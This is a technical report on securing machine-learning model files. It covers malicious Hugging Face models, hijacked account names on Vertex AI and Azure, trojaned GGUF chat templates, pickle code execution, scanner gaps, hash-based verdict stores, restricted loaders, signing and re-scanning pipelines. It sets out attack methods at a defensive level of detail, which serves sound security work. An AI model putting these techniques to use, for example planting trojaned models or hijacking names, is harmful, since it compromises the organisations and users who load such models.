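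Saraf and Balassiano showed that large companies relied on names in this way. Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, offered Hugging Face models that Google had verified as suitable for deployment. Some of these models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that opened a remote connection to their own server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited permissions. They did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service.

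Saraf and Balassiano also found models with reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and references to such names in thousands of open-source projects. Users of these projects could receive an attacker's files without choosing to download anything from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack but describe no case of a criminal using it, so how often it happens is unknown.

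Google responded by checking every day for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and stopping users from deploying them. This closes most of the gap, but the check misses a model if an attacker registers the owner's old name before the check runs, because the account then exists again.

Storing verdicts by content hash is a better defence because the attacker's files have no verdict, even if the attacker now owns the model's name. An organisation that refuses to load unscanned files will therefore scan them before loading them, though the scan may miss the attack.

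Blocking known attackers by account name is also unreliable. The account in the JFrog case changed its name between publishing its first and second malicious models, so a block on the old name would not have stopped the second model. The account's internal number stayed the same.

### What pinning a revision fixes and misses

Pinning a revision means requesting a model by the identifier of one commit, so that later changes to the repository have no effect. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, and Hugging Face's software supports it through the "revision" setting. The setting also accepts branches and tags, but a publisher can move these to other commits, so only a commit identifier keeps the files the same.

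Pinning works well against changes made after approval. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's revision of 24 November would not have received the malicious template. Pinning also protects against re-registered names. Git, the system that stores the repositories, calculates a commit's identifier from its files and history. An attacker who recreates the repository can't in practice reproduce the old identifier, so a request for the pinned revision should fail instead of delivering the attacker's files.

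Pinning does not show that the pinned files are safe. The revision of 24 November already contained the trojan, and anyone who pinned it would have kept the trojan. KIberblick makes the same point about hashes, which show only that a file has not changed. Pinning can also delay a repair, because a user who has pinned a malicious revision will not receive the publisher's corrected version.

Pinning also covers only one repository, and a model can depend on several. In the Transformers flaw described earlier, Transformers ran code from another repository named in the model's configuration file. Pinning the model keeps the configuration file from changing, but the other repository's owner can still change the code at any time, and if the owner deletes their account, a stranger can register the name. The same problem can arise without a flaw, because a configuration file can legitimately name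 another repository as the source of custom code, which the user may have agreed to run. The user then has to pin the code's revision separately. Small add-on models called adapters raise a similar problem, since they usually refer by name to the larger model they modify.

Pinning every reference is also hard. Saraf and Balassiano found model names in default settings, comments, documentation and example notebooks, as well as in the code that loads models. Developers may pin the model in a project's main program but forget the default used when a user doesn't choose one. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend searching code for model names and reviewing them like any other software dependency.

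For sensitive systems, they recommend scanning the whole repository and then copying it to storage that the organisation controls. This gives more protection than pinning, because neither the publisher nor Hugging Face can affect the copied files. However, a configuration file in the copy can still make the loader download code from other repositories. The organisation can copy those repositories too, or block downloads on the machines that load models.

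### Gaps in public scan records

A hub's scan results may not cover the revision an organisation has pinned, so the organisation needs to check this before relying on them. For example, Protect AI's public *enguard / small-guard-32m-en-prompt-safety-nvidia-aegis* page lists nine revisions of a small model for detecting unsafe prompts. Two have scan dates, 29 and 31 October 2025, and the other seven are labelled "Never scanned".

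The seven labels may represent fewer than seven sets of unexamined weights. A revision includes every file in the repository at that point, including unchanged ones. Judging by their descriptions, five of the nine commits updated only the README file, so several revisions probably contain the same weights. If the weights in the scanned revision of 31 October match those in an earlier one, the scan covered both. The page doesn't list hashes, so a user would have to compare the files on Hugging Face.

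The scan of 29 October covered the repository's initial commit, which on Hugging Face usually contains no weights, so it probably did not check the model's weights.

Other records show old scans. Palo Alto Networks' *fiojanea / Wan_files* page lists the last scan as 18 June 2025, before researchers disclosed the Transformers and Diffusers flaws of 2026. Whether this matters depends on the files in the repository and on which rules the company has added since that scan.

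These two pages and the one described earlier are only examples, so they can't show how common such gaps are. Measuring that would require taking a random sample of repositories and comparing each revision's hashes with the scan records.

### Copies that outlive a takedown

When Hugging Face disables a repository, nobody can download from it, but existing copies remain. Downloads of the five malicious GGUF models continued after Düzgün published the findings. Faisal reports a total of 2,807 downloads on 28 November, 379 more than the day before. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then.

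The copy that KIberblick found on Ollama was still available on 29 November and had 173 downloads. It came from timdedid, whose three models on Hugging Face were identical to one another. The same file was therefore available under four names, and Hugging Face could disable only three of them. An organisation that had blocked all four names would still have been at risk from a copy under a fifth name, but blocking the content hash would have covered every exact copy.

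Copies inside an organisation can be harder to find. KIberblick advises searching servers, caches and internal model registries, and using hashes to find renamed files. A cache may contain several revisions of one model, because Hugging Face's download software normally keeps old revisions until someone deletes them. A computer could therefore hold two revisions of the same Mir2k model, one with the malicious template and one without it.

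A search for the hash of the final version would find only one of these. Copies from before 26 November contain the same trojan but have different hashes. Finding them all therefore requires the hashes of all versions, or a scanner that checks for bytes after the last tensor.

Even a complete list of hashes won't find derived copies. If someone made a smaller quantised copy of a Mir2k model, the conversion program would probably keep the template and drop the bytes after the last tensor, because such programs normally copy only the metadata and tensors. The new file would have a new hash and no trojan, but its template would still contain instructions for users to run a command. Programs that convert safetensors models to GGUF also normally copy the template, so they can carry over a malicious one.

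A program that converts a pickle file to safetensors usually has to load the pickle file first, so malicious code in the file could run during the conversion. The new safetensors file doesn't contain the pickle instructions, so a clean scan of it is no evidence that the conversion was safe. The organisation therefore has to scan the original before converting it.

To find derived copies, an organisation needs a record of which file each copy came from. If it later learns that the original was malicious, it can re-scan every derived copy and trace who loaded it. Without that record, it has to scan every file that could contain the same template. Scanning small template files takes little time, but the organisation first has to find the GGUF files, and it is most likely to miss those that nobody entered in the inventory.

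## Whether models should be scanned on every load

Nobody can re-scan a file they don't know they have, but a forgotten or replaced file usually does no harm until a program loads it. Scanning every model file each time a program loads it therefore looks like a simple way to close many of the gaps described so far. The case for it has four premises:

1. The file's bytes may have changed since the last scan.
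2. The scanner may have improved since then.
3. Malicious code does its harm during loading, so a check just before loading is the last chance to stop it.
4. The organisation can bear the cost.

The main alternative is a hash lookup. Just before loading a file, a program computes its content hash and looks for a stored verdict on that hash from the current scanner, rules and settings. If the verdict is clean, the program loads the file. If it finds no current verdict, it scans the file and stores the result before deciding whether to load it.

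### Whether the premises hold

A stored file's bytes can change. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues for checking models "ideally every time before use", partly because insiders can tamper with them, and cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at the technology company ByteDance. Google (2025) also recommends verifying a model's integrity before any use. Both recommend checking that the bytes are unchanged, which a hash does better than a scan. A scanner flags changed bytes only if the new content breaks one of its rules, so it would probably miss an insider's change to the weights alone, which a hash check would catch.

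Scanners improve, but far less often than programs load models. Suppose an organisation loads 40 distinct model files a total of 2,000 times a day, or about 50 times each. With picklescan, which has recently had a new release about every 19 days, scanning on every load would mean scanning each file about 950 times with the same version. Only the first of those scans could change the verdict. With an antivirus engine that updates daily, 49 of every 50 scans would still be redundant.

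Malicious code in a pickle file usually runs when the file is loaded. But Kellas and colleagues also consider attackers who replace one of the model's methods so that the code runs only when a program later uses the model. A chat template also runs after loading, in every conversation. A check before loading can stop these attacks too, but it doesn't help with a model that is already in memory.

When a program loads a model, it can also check which loader it is about to use. If the machine still has Keras 3.8, for example, the program can refuse a .keras file even if a scanner found nothing wrong with it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a policy that forbids pickle files even if they have a valid signature.

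These are good reasons to make a decision at every load, but that decision can be based on a hash lookup instead of a new scan each time. The lookup happens at the same moment and also responds to changed bytes and new scanner versions.

Either check works only if every load goes through it, which can be difficult to arrange. Fickling can hook into Python's pickle module and check files as a program loads them. The developer has to switch this on before the program imports PyTorch or any other library that uses pickle, according to PyPI's *Fickling* page. If the developer protects only one block of code, Fickling doesn't check files loaded outside it. The security company Miggo describes a flaw in Fickling versions up to 0.1.8, in which the setting meant to check every load missed three of pickle's loading functions. A malicious file loaded through one of these could run its code while the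 developer believed the protection was on. Trail of Bits has since added the missing functions.

### When a hash lookup gives the same protection

Scanning a model again on load will give the same verdict if the scanner uses fixed rules and the file bytes, scanner version, rules and settings have not changed since the last scan. In that case, looking up the stored verdict protects as well as a new scan.

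Docs.rs' *sandbox-scan 0.1.1* page describes a general malware scanning tool that stores each result under the file's content hash, with a version number for the rules. A stored result counts only if its rules version matches the current one. When the developers raise the number, all older results stop counting at once, without being deleted.

The developers raise the number by hand when they change their own rules, but the tool also runs ClamAV, whose signatures change separately. Their instructions for raising the number don't mention these signatures, so old clean results could stay in use after new signatures arrive. Scanning on every load would apply the new signatures immediately.

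The two approaches compare as follows:

| Situation | Scan on every load | Hash lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the file | Scans the new bytes | Finds no verdict, so scans the new bytes |
| The organisation installs a new scanner version | Uses it at the next load | Finds no current verdict, so scans the file |
| A cloud scanner's rules change without notice | Uses the new rules | May accept a stale verdict |
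| The scanner's verdict varies between runs | May change its verdict at any load | Keeps one verdict until the next update |
| An attacker can edit the stored verdicts | Unaffected | May accept a forged clean verdict |
| The scanner is down | Can't check any file | Can still check files with current verdicts |

An organisation that can't tell when a cloud scanner's rules change can set a maximum age for verdicts. With a limit of one day, the organisation in the example would run at most 40 scans a day instead of 2,000.

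Variation in a scanner's verdicts on the same file is mostly a reason not to scan on every load. At the 0.7% false-alarm rate that Qin and colleagues measured for DITTO, scanning 2,000 loads of harmless files a day would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Scanning each of the 40 files once per release would produce about one false alarm every three or four releases. Repeated scans give more chances to catch a malicious file that one run missed, but an organisation can get the same benefit by running the scanner several times before it stores a verdict.

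Only the lookup carries a risk of forged verdicts. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that a store of earlier results can become a target. Only the scanning service should be able to write to the store, not people who can upload models.

### What each approach costs

In eBay's tests, ModelScan took a median of 14.3 seconds per file. At that speed, scanning on all 2,000 loads would take about 7.9 hours a day. If the organisation stores verdicts, it has to scan the 40 files only once per scanner release, which takes under ten minutes.

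These figures depend heavily on how Lan and colleagues measured the time. Their artificial files were probably small, and they did not record what hardware they used. Their timings also include starting the scanner again for each file. Qin and colleagues measured an average of only 0.162 seconds for ModelScan on a MacBook, although their files ranged from 42 bytes to 31.7 GB. That is almost 90 times faster. Start-up time may explain much of the difference, but neither team investigated it. The daily cost varies accordingly:

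| Scanner | Measured by | Seconds per file | 2,000 loads a day | 40 files, once per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 14.3 | 7.9 hours | 9.5 minutes |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 0.96 | 32 minutes | 39 seconds |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 0.065 | 2.2 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 0.162 | 5.4 minutes | 6.5 seconds |
| Picklescan | Qin and colleagues | 0.206 | 6.9 minutes | 8.2 seconds |
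| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.3 hours | 2.8 minutes |

The fourth premise is therefore true for some scanners but doubtful for others. A delay of 0.2 seconds before each load would hardly matter, but 14 seconds would annoy people and slow a service that starts new servers when demand rises.

Much less is known about very large files, because neither Promptfoo nor the two research teams give scan times for individual ones. Qin and colleagues' low averages suggest that file size has little effect on how long pickle scanners take, probably because the instructions are a small part of a PyTorch archive and the scanner can skip the weights. But an average over about a thousand files is weak evidence about the largest ones. Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage* page shows ModelAudit stopping its scan of a file after 300 seconds and suggests raising the limit to two hours for very large models.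 Two hours is a limit, not a measured time, but it suggests that some scans take far longer than a few seconds. A two-hour scan before every load would be impractical.

The hash lookup also takes longer for larger files, because computing a hash means reading every byte. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm, for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Spoczynski and Melara put the time at several minutes for a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching 1 TB. If each of the 40 files took 26 seconds to hash, 2,000 lookups would take more than 14 hours a day, longer than scanning on every load even at ModelScan's slower speed. The figure of under ten minutes covers only the scanning, not the hashing. Fetching a stored verdict adds almost no time, since Protect AI answers such requests in about 8 milliseconds.

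The most effective way for an organisation to reduce the time spent hashing is to compute the hash once, then keep the file where nobody can change it, so that programs can rely on the recorded hash. Sigstore's model-signing library can split large files into parts and hash them in parallel, which is much faster but makes the signature file larger. CoSAI points out that users need to check only the files they will load, which helps when a repository offers the same model in several formats. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, computes hashes on a graphics processor (GPU). With SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, it was up to 30 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor.

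### The gap between checking and loading

A scanner usually opens a file by its path and reads it. The loader then opens the same path and reads the file again. Anyone who can write to the file's folder can swap the file between the two reads, and the loader will load bytes that the scanner never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Scanning on every load shortens this gap from months to seconds but doesn't close it. A hash check has the same gap if the loader reads the file again afterwards. CoSAI advises verifying a model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check leaves an attacker little time, but the Diffusers flaw described earlier involved a gap of only about 0.3 seconds.

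One way to close the gap is read-only storage. A program copies the file into the store, makes the copy read-only, and only then computes its hash or scans it. If the check came first, someone could change the file before it became read-only. Preventing the loading program from changing the file isn't enough if another account, such as a shared upload account, can still write to the store.

The other way is to read the file into memory once, hash or scan those bytes, and pass the same bytes to the loader. This works on ordinary storage but requires enough memory for the whole file, which may be impractical at 100 GB. Keeping the file open between the check and the load is not enough, because another program may still be able to overwrite its contents.

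Like a scan, both methods have to cover every file that the loader reads, including any code it downloads from elsewhere.

Sentry closes the gap for weights by checking them after they reach the GPU's memory, where the model will use them. This doesn't protect against malicious pickle files, because the loader has to execute a pickle file's instructions to get the tensors out. Any malicious code would run before Sentry checked anything. Spoczynski and Melara's system is similarly meant to stop attackers from altering weights on their way to the GPU, but its full protection depends on Intel hardware features that were not yet available when they wrote. Both systems are useful against sabotaged weights, but they can't replace a check before loading.

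### A server that never reloads its model

Suppose a server loaded a pickle file in September 2025, after picklescan 0.0.31 found nothing in it, and has been running ever since. In March 2026, picklescan 1.0.4 adds rules that would flag the file. Neither a scan on every load nor a hash lookup at load time would apply the new rules, because the server never loads the file again. The organisation could run 2,000 scans a day on its other models, and one of its busiest servers would still be relying on a six-month-old result.

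To find this file, the organisation has to re-scan its stored files after the scanner update, whether or not anyone loads them. It also needs a record of the hash of the file the server loaded, because the file on the disk may have changed since then. A simple addition is to restart every server at least once a week and check its model each time, so that no server relies on a check more than a week old.

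If the malicious code ran during loading in September, the team also has to find out what it did and replace any passwords and keys that the server could reach. Restarting the server before removing the file might run the code again. With a malicious chat template, by contrast, taking the model out of service stops the harm immediately.

Spoczynski and Melara note that systems rarely keep checking a model after loading it. They propose repeated checks, which in their example run every 30 seconds while the model is running. These could reveal tampering with the weights in memory, but they would not help here, because the file was malicious from the start and never changed.

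### What restricted loaders guarantee

A restricted loader checks a file as it loads it, so there is no gap in which to swap the file and no stored verdict that can become stale. It also doesn't need to recognise an attack, because it refuses every function that isn't on its approved list, including dangerous ones that researchers haven't yet found and added to a scanner's denylist.

PyTorch's weights-only loader uses one list for all models, while PickleBall gives each library its own. In the first of its two stages, before anyone loads a model, PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting with the definition of the model's class. It records what kinds of objects such a model contains, then what those objects contain, and so on until it finds nothing new. From this it builds a list of what a pickle file may import and a much shorter list of what the file may call. For the YOLOv11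 library, PickleBall allowed 1,816 imports but only 61 calls.

The second stage happens during loading. If the file contains an import that is not on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and continues. It stops with an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. For example, leftover training records often refer to unlisted functions that aren't needed to run the model, and the placeholders let models with such records load normally.

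In Kellas and colleagues' tests, PickleBall and the weights-only loader both blocked every malicious model. Of the 252 benign models, PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) and the weights-only loader loaded 157 (62.3%). The results varied by library. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models from flair, while the weights-only loader loaded none. But PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 YOLOv11 models, many of which use inconsistent names for the same functions. Blocking benign models is a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because people who can't load a model they need may switch the protection off.

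PickleBall added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, to loading times. However, Kellas and colleagues compared it with the Python version of the pickle machine, not the faster C version, so the slowdown in normal use is probably greater. Preparing a library's lists took a median of 14 seconds, about as long as one ModelScan run in eBay's tests, but this is necessary only when the library changes.

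PickleBall's guarantee depends on analyzing each library's source code correctly, and Kellas and colleagues had to adjust 5 of the 16 libraries by hand first. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers know of no such attack. The weights-only loader can fail because of mistakes in its own code, such as the PyTorch flaw described earlier. Both loaders restrict only pickle instructions, so they don't check chat templates or separate Python files.

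Fickling's hook can also act as a restricted loader. Trail of Bits explains that the hook's machine learning mode checks every import against an allowlist while the file loads and raises an error if one isn't listed. If Fickling refuses a model, users can add the missing imports to the allowlist, but they then have to judge whether those imports are safe.

### What a signature proves

Model signing lets people check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for this. The publisher lists the model's files, including weights and configuration files, with a hash for each, and signs the whole list with a private key. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

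In CoSAI's procedure for verifying such a model, the user first decides which publishers to trust, then checks that one of them made the signature. Next, the user hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. The model passes only if every file matches. Checking for extra files also matters, because an attacker could add a Python file that is not on the list.

A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. Mir2k, the account behind the GGUF campaign described earlier, could have signed its models, and the signatures would have correctly shown that Mir2k published them. An insider could also tamper with a model before the publisher signs it, which is why CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible. The different protections therefore answer different questions:

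| Protection | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Completed clean scan | The scanner's rules flagged nothing in these bytes | That the rules cover every attack |
| Matching content hash | These are the bytes that received the stored verdict | That the verdict was right |
| Weights-only loader | Pickle instructions can use only operations on a short fixed list, if the loader has no flaws | That benign models will load, or that other files are safe |
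| PickleBall | Pickle instructions can call only what the library appears to need | That nobody can misuse the permitted functions |
| Valid signature | The named publisher signed these files and nobody has changed them since | That the publisher is honest or the files are harmless |

A signature can link a new version of a model to the publisher of the earlier one, which a stored hash can't do. Someone who re-registers a deleted account's name can upload new files under that name, but can't sign them as the original publisher without that publisher's key or login. This helps only if the organisation refuses unsigned models from publishers that normally sign, because otherwise the attacker can leave out the signature.

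Few models have signatures so far. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and says it was the first major model hub to do this. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. An organisation that accepted only signed models would probably have to give up many of the models it uses.

Signing can also protect stored verdicts. CoSAI's guide allows signed statements about a model's properties, such as a test score. An organisation could sign a scan verdict the same way, along with the file's hash, scanner version, rules and date. Someone with access to the verdict store could then delete verdicts but could not forge a clean one without the signing key.

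### Whether to block or allow when the scanner fails

If the scanner works on other files but fails on one, the safest response is to block that file, because an attacker may have built it to make the scanner fail. In eBay's tests of ModelScan, allowing such files would have let most of the attacks through. Promptfoo's example of a custom scanner reports any error as a critical finding, so software that looks only at critical findings will still block the file. But ModelAudit reports only a warning when a file is too large to scan, so the same software might let that file through.

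Blocking files that have no valid scan result also stops harmless ones, but another scanner can often judge them. Qin and colleagues found 685 harmless pickle files without a valid result on Hugging Face, and an organisation that relied only on Hugging Face's results would have to block them all. If it ran picklescan itself, it would get a verdict on 98.4% of them, leaving about 11 without one. But picklescan wrongly flagged about 23% of the files it judged, so someone would have to investigate more than 150 warnings. ModelScan would give fewer false alarms but leave about 210 files without a verdict.

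When the scanner is down, the choice is harder because the failure doesn't indicate whether the file is safe. An organisation that scans on every load would have about 83 unchecked loads during a one-hour outage. Blocking them could prevent production servers from restarting, but allowing them could let a malicious file load. An attacker able to overload the scanner could cause such an outage deliberately.

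Stored verdicts make this choice much easier, because an outage affects only files without a current verdict. A reasonable policy depends on what the organisation already knows about the file:

| What the organisation knows | Response |
|---|---|
| The file has a current clean verdict | Load it, even if the scanner is down |
| The bytes had a clean verdict from the previous scanner version, and the scanner is down | Load it for a limited time, with a restricted loader if possible |
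| The same, but the new version detects an attack already in use against this format | Block it until the scanner works |
| The bytes have no verdict, and the scanner is down | Block it until the scanner works |
| The scanner fails on this file but works on others | Block it and investigate |
| The scanner doesn't support the format | Block it unless another scanner can judge it or someone approves an exception |

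Allowing a stale clean verdict for a few hours is a small risk in most cases, because the file has not changed since it passed and the organisation would have loaded it the day before the scanner update. A file with no verdict is riskier, because an attacker would need a new download or a replaced file to get in.

An outage is riskiest just after a scanner update, when none of the 40 files has a current verdict. In a design like sandbox-scan's, the update invalidates all old results, so the organisation could not tell a file that passed the day before from one that was never scanned. It should therefore keep old verdicts, marked as stale, until new ones replace them.

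## How a re-scanning pipeline is designed

A scanner update can make all of an organisation's verdicts stale at once, but people still need to load models. A re-scanning pipeline is a set of programs that works out which files a change affects, scans them to replace their old verdicts, and decides which files a program may load.

### The parts of a pipeline

The pipeline starts from the inventory, which should list each model file's content hash, format, publisher and revision, all its locations, and the programs that load it. For a converted or quantised copy, the inventory should also list the original's hash. The pipeline can't scan files that are missing from the inventory. For example, Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a service that scans models registered in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for building and running models. The service doesn't support registries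 or workspaces that use a private network link, so models kept there need another scanner.

Model files should be in storage that uses each file's content hash as its address. A changed file then gets a new address, and identical files with different names share one address and one verdict. Google Cloud similarly scans each container image (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run) once, based on its hash, so adding or changing a label doesn't cause another scan.

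The verdict store keeps the result of every scan. *The Antivirus API* describes a simple store that Crown Commercial Service, the British government's purchasing agency, built for uploaded documents. The store attaches each verdict to one unchangeable version of a file, along with the scan time and the versions of ClamAV and its virus definitions. The software has to delete the old verdict before writing a new one, so that the details always describe a single scan. A store for model files should keep the old verdicts too, because the gate may need them during an outage.

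Triggers are the events that start a scan, and the queue holds the files waiting for one. Crown Commercial Service avoided a queue by having Amazon's notification service call the scanner after each upload. The notification service waits at most 15 seconds for a response and stops after five retries. This suits small documents, but when eBay tested ModelScan, some scans took longer than 15 seconds. A pipeline for model files therefore needs a queue that can hold a file for as long as necessary.

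Scan workers take files from the queue and run the scanner. An attacker may have built a file to crash or take over the scanner, so each worker should run in isolation, with no passwords or network access and with limits on time and memory. It should return its result to a separate service that writes to the verdict store, so a compromised worker could give a false result for its own file but could not change the verdicts on other files.

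Different formats need different scanners. Bailo, the British intelligence agency GCHQ's system for managing models, sends model files to ModelScan and container images to the vulnerability scanner Trivy, according to GCHQ's *Artefact Scanners*. A pipeline that chooses the scanner by file extension alone would share one of picklescan's flaws. JFrog's Xray scanner also checks a file's first bytes, according to the company's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.

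The last part of the pipeline is the gate, which uses the hash lookup described earlier to decide whether a program may load a model. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from the package-hosting company Cloudsmith, describes a policy that rejects any Hugging Face model unless the hub's scan is complete and the result is "SAFE". This correctly blocks models with incomplete scans, but the policy doesn't check the scan's date or the scanner's version, so it would accept a stale verdict.

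The whole process, from trigger to decision, looks like this:

```
A verdict is current if it used today's scanner, rules and
settings, and is younger than the maximum age.

When a trigger fires, for each file it affects:
    if the file has a current verdict, skip it
    if saved facts are enough to apply the new rules,
        apply them and store the new verdict
    otherwise, add the file's hash to the queue

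Each worker:
    take the most urgent hash from the queue
    read the file, check its hash and scan it in isolation
    return the outcome and any facts worth saving

The gate, for each file the loader will read:
    latest scan flagged it or was incomplete -> refuse
    current clean verdict                    -> accept
    stale clean verdict, in grace period     -> accept, scan soon
    anything else                            -> refuse, scan next
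Load the model only if the gate accepts every file.
```

Without the grace period, the gate would block nearly every model after a scanner update until the model was re-scanned. The period should be slightly longer than a full re-scan takes. If an update detects an attack already in use, the grace period should be zero for the affected formats.

### What a verdict record must hold

A scan record has to identify everything the verdict depends on: the file, the scanner version, the rules and the settings. It also needs the revision, the time, the outcome and the names of any skipped files.

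Two published formats leave out some of this information. The first is the set of fields that Palo Alto Networks lists for its model scanner's log. The second is the vulnerability scan attestation defined by Cosign, a tool for signing software. An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software, and this one follows a general structure called in-toto. It is meant for container images, but its result field could hold a model scanner's output.

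| What the record needs | Palo Alto Networks' log | Cosign's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | No field | Yes, in the in-toto part |
| Revision | Yes, but the sample value is "main" | No field |
| Scanner version | Yes | Yes, but optional |
| Rules version | Only the number of active rules | Version of the vulnerability database, but optional |
| Settings | Name and identifier of the group of rules | Options used to run the scanner |
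| Time | Start | Start and finish |
| Outcome | Allowed, blocked or error | The scanner's full result |
| Files skipped | Only the number | Only if the scanner's result lists them |

A log entry that gives the version as "main" and has no content hash isn't enough to identify the files that Palo Alto Networks' scanner examined. The version field can hold other identifiers, so an organisation could probably fix this by requesting each model by its commit. The sample log entry also gives only the number of active rules and skipped files. Its count of eight active rules would stay the same if one rule replaced another, and its one skipped file could be a harmless README or the model's weights.

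Cosign's format requires only the scan's start and finish times. It can record more, but a valid attestation may not identify the scanner or its database. One of the sample options tells Trivy not to update its database before scanning. A scan with that option could use very old rules, which is a good reason to record the settings as well as the time. A related format on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go software, also records when the database was last updated.

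A hash of the scanner's configuration file can show whether any setting has changed, without the tedium of recording each one separately. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, accepts such a hash as evidence that nobody has altered the approved settings (*Vulnerability Scanning*).

A scan's outcome needs more than two or three possible values because it determines what the pipeline does next. Lan and colleagues used six in their tests at eBay: detected, clean, not applicable, incomplete, scanner error and non-security finding. A scanner error may be worth another attempt, while a file in an unsupported format should wait until a new version of the scanner can read it. The outcome should also be separate from the decision to load the model. Palo Alto Networks' rules can warn without blocking, so a model may be allowed even though the scanner found a problem.

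### What should trigger a scan

Four kinds of events can make a scan necessary, and each leaves a gap that another can fill:

| Trigger | Files to scan | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New file or revision | Files with new hashes | Attacks that only later rules detect |
| New scanner version or rules | Files in the formats that the update affects | Rule changes that a cloud scanner's maker doesn't announce |
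| New advisory | Files in the affected format, once a scanner can detect the problem | Flaws without an advisory, or with a late one |
| Elapsed time | Files whose verdicts have reached the age limit | Nothing permanently, but new rules may have to wait |

An advisory shouldn't start a re-scan by itself, because the result will be the same if no scanner has a new rule. It should prompt someone to look for a scanner update and perhaps to block the affected format until one is available. For container images, Amazon Web Services waits until it has added a new CVE to its own database, then re-scans only the images for which that CVE is relevant.

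Elapsed time can trigger a re-scan. FedRAMP, for example, has required scans for malicious code at least once a week. With weekly scans, a new rule takes an average of three and a half days to reach a given file, and at most seven. That is slow if the organisation knows about the new rule, but much better than never applying it.

Triggers can also fail. Amazon's notifications may not arrive, so Crown Commercial Service runs a job every night that looks for unscanned files from the last 48 hours. Because the job covers two days, the next run can make up for one that fails. The agency would have preferred to check every file, but it stores each verdict with the file and can't read all the verdicts at once from Amazon's storage. An organisation that keeps its verdicts in a separate database can compare them with its whole inventory every night and find every file without a current verdict, whichever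 trigger failed.

### How often existing services scan

Services that publish a scan frequency often don't make clear whether it applies to files they have already scanned. Hugging Face now writes that its ClamAV scan is "triggered at each commit". An earlier version of its page added "or when you visit a repository page". Neither version makes clear whether a commit leads to a new scan of the repository's unchanged files, or whether a visit led to a new scan of files that already had a result. If visits did lead to new scans of those files, removing that trigger would have left many models with older verdicts.

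Microsoft's model scanning, still in preview, runs once a week. Microsoft writes that the service "continuously monitors models for risk", which suggests that each weekly scan includes old models, but Microsoft doesn't say so directly. Someone who registers a model just after the weekly scan could wait almost seven days for a verdict. Developers can avoid the wait by starting a scan themselves when they build or release software.

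Microsoft's service also can't scan files larger than 10 GB, so re-scanning them would never produce a verdict. A single-file GGUF model with four bits per weight reaches that size at about 20 billion weights.

JFrog's Xray scans models on Hugging Face every few hours to examine new and updated models quickly. JFrog also continuously updates a database of known malicious models. This may help with an old model that JFrog later recognises as malicious, but JFrog doesn't explain whether it re-scans old models when its scanner improves.

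Bailo scans a file when someone uploads it. To scan it again, a user has to select "Rescan" manually, according to GCHQ's *Scanning Files*. GCHQ doesn't mention any automatic re-scan, and by default Bailo requires a 60-minute wait between scans of the same file. A manual option is useful when someone doubts a particular verdict, but it is impractical for re-scanning thousands of files after an update.

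The malware analysis company ReversingLabs explains in *Analysis Rescans* that it repeats its static analysis of a file only when someone submits the file again, because it handles so many files. Antivirus scans take fewer resources to repeat, so it runs some automatically. A file of special interest is scanned again after 24 hours, and a file that may go on a list of trusted files is scanned again unless it has had at least two scans in the last 14 days. Looking up a file's hash returns the latest saved result and doesn't start a scan.

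| Service | New files | Old files |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (ClamAV) | At each commit | Unclear |
| Microsoft (preview) | Once a week | Probably once a week |
| JFrog Xray | Every few hours | Unclear |
| Bailo | On upload | When a user asks |
| ReversingLabs, static analysis | On submission | When someone submits the file again |
| ReversingLabs, antivirus | On submission | Automatically for some files |

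An organisation that relies on one of these services to re-scan old files should ask the provider what starts a re-scan, or check whether their scan dates change after an update.

### Re-evaluation and its limits

The pipeline can sometimes apply new rules to facts saved from an earlier scan instead of having the scanner read every file again. This is called a re-evaluation.

Makers of container scanners already do this. Palo Alto Networks' *Scan re-evaluation process* describes how the company's Cortex product saves a list of the software in each container image and checks the lists against information about new vulnerabilities as it arrives. Cortex also regularly checks for new malware verdicts on the files in each image. But it has to scan the image again, for example after an update to the scanning engine, to update its findings on compliance with security policies or on secrets, such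 as passwords left in the image.

For pickle files, the most useful information to save is the list of imported functions, which Hugging Face's pickle scan already extracts. When a scanner's maker adds a function to the denylist, the pipeline can search the saved lists in seconds, even for a large collection, and flag the files that import it.

The pipeline has to save every import, including those that seem harmless. If it saves only the suspicious ones, it will have no record of a function that researchers later find to be dangerous.

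Picklescan's history suggests that re-evaluation would be enough more often than not. Of the 22 flaws counted earlier, 13 were functions or modules missing from the denylist, so re-evaluating a complete list of each file's imports would have been enough. The same is probably true of another two, where picklescan recognised a function only in its plainest form. The other seven affected how picklescan opened or read files, so they required a full re-scan.

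If an old version of the scanner missed an import, applying new rules to its saved list will miss the import again. The pipeline should therefore store the scanner version with each list and discard the list when a parsing fix shows that it may be incomplete.

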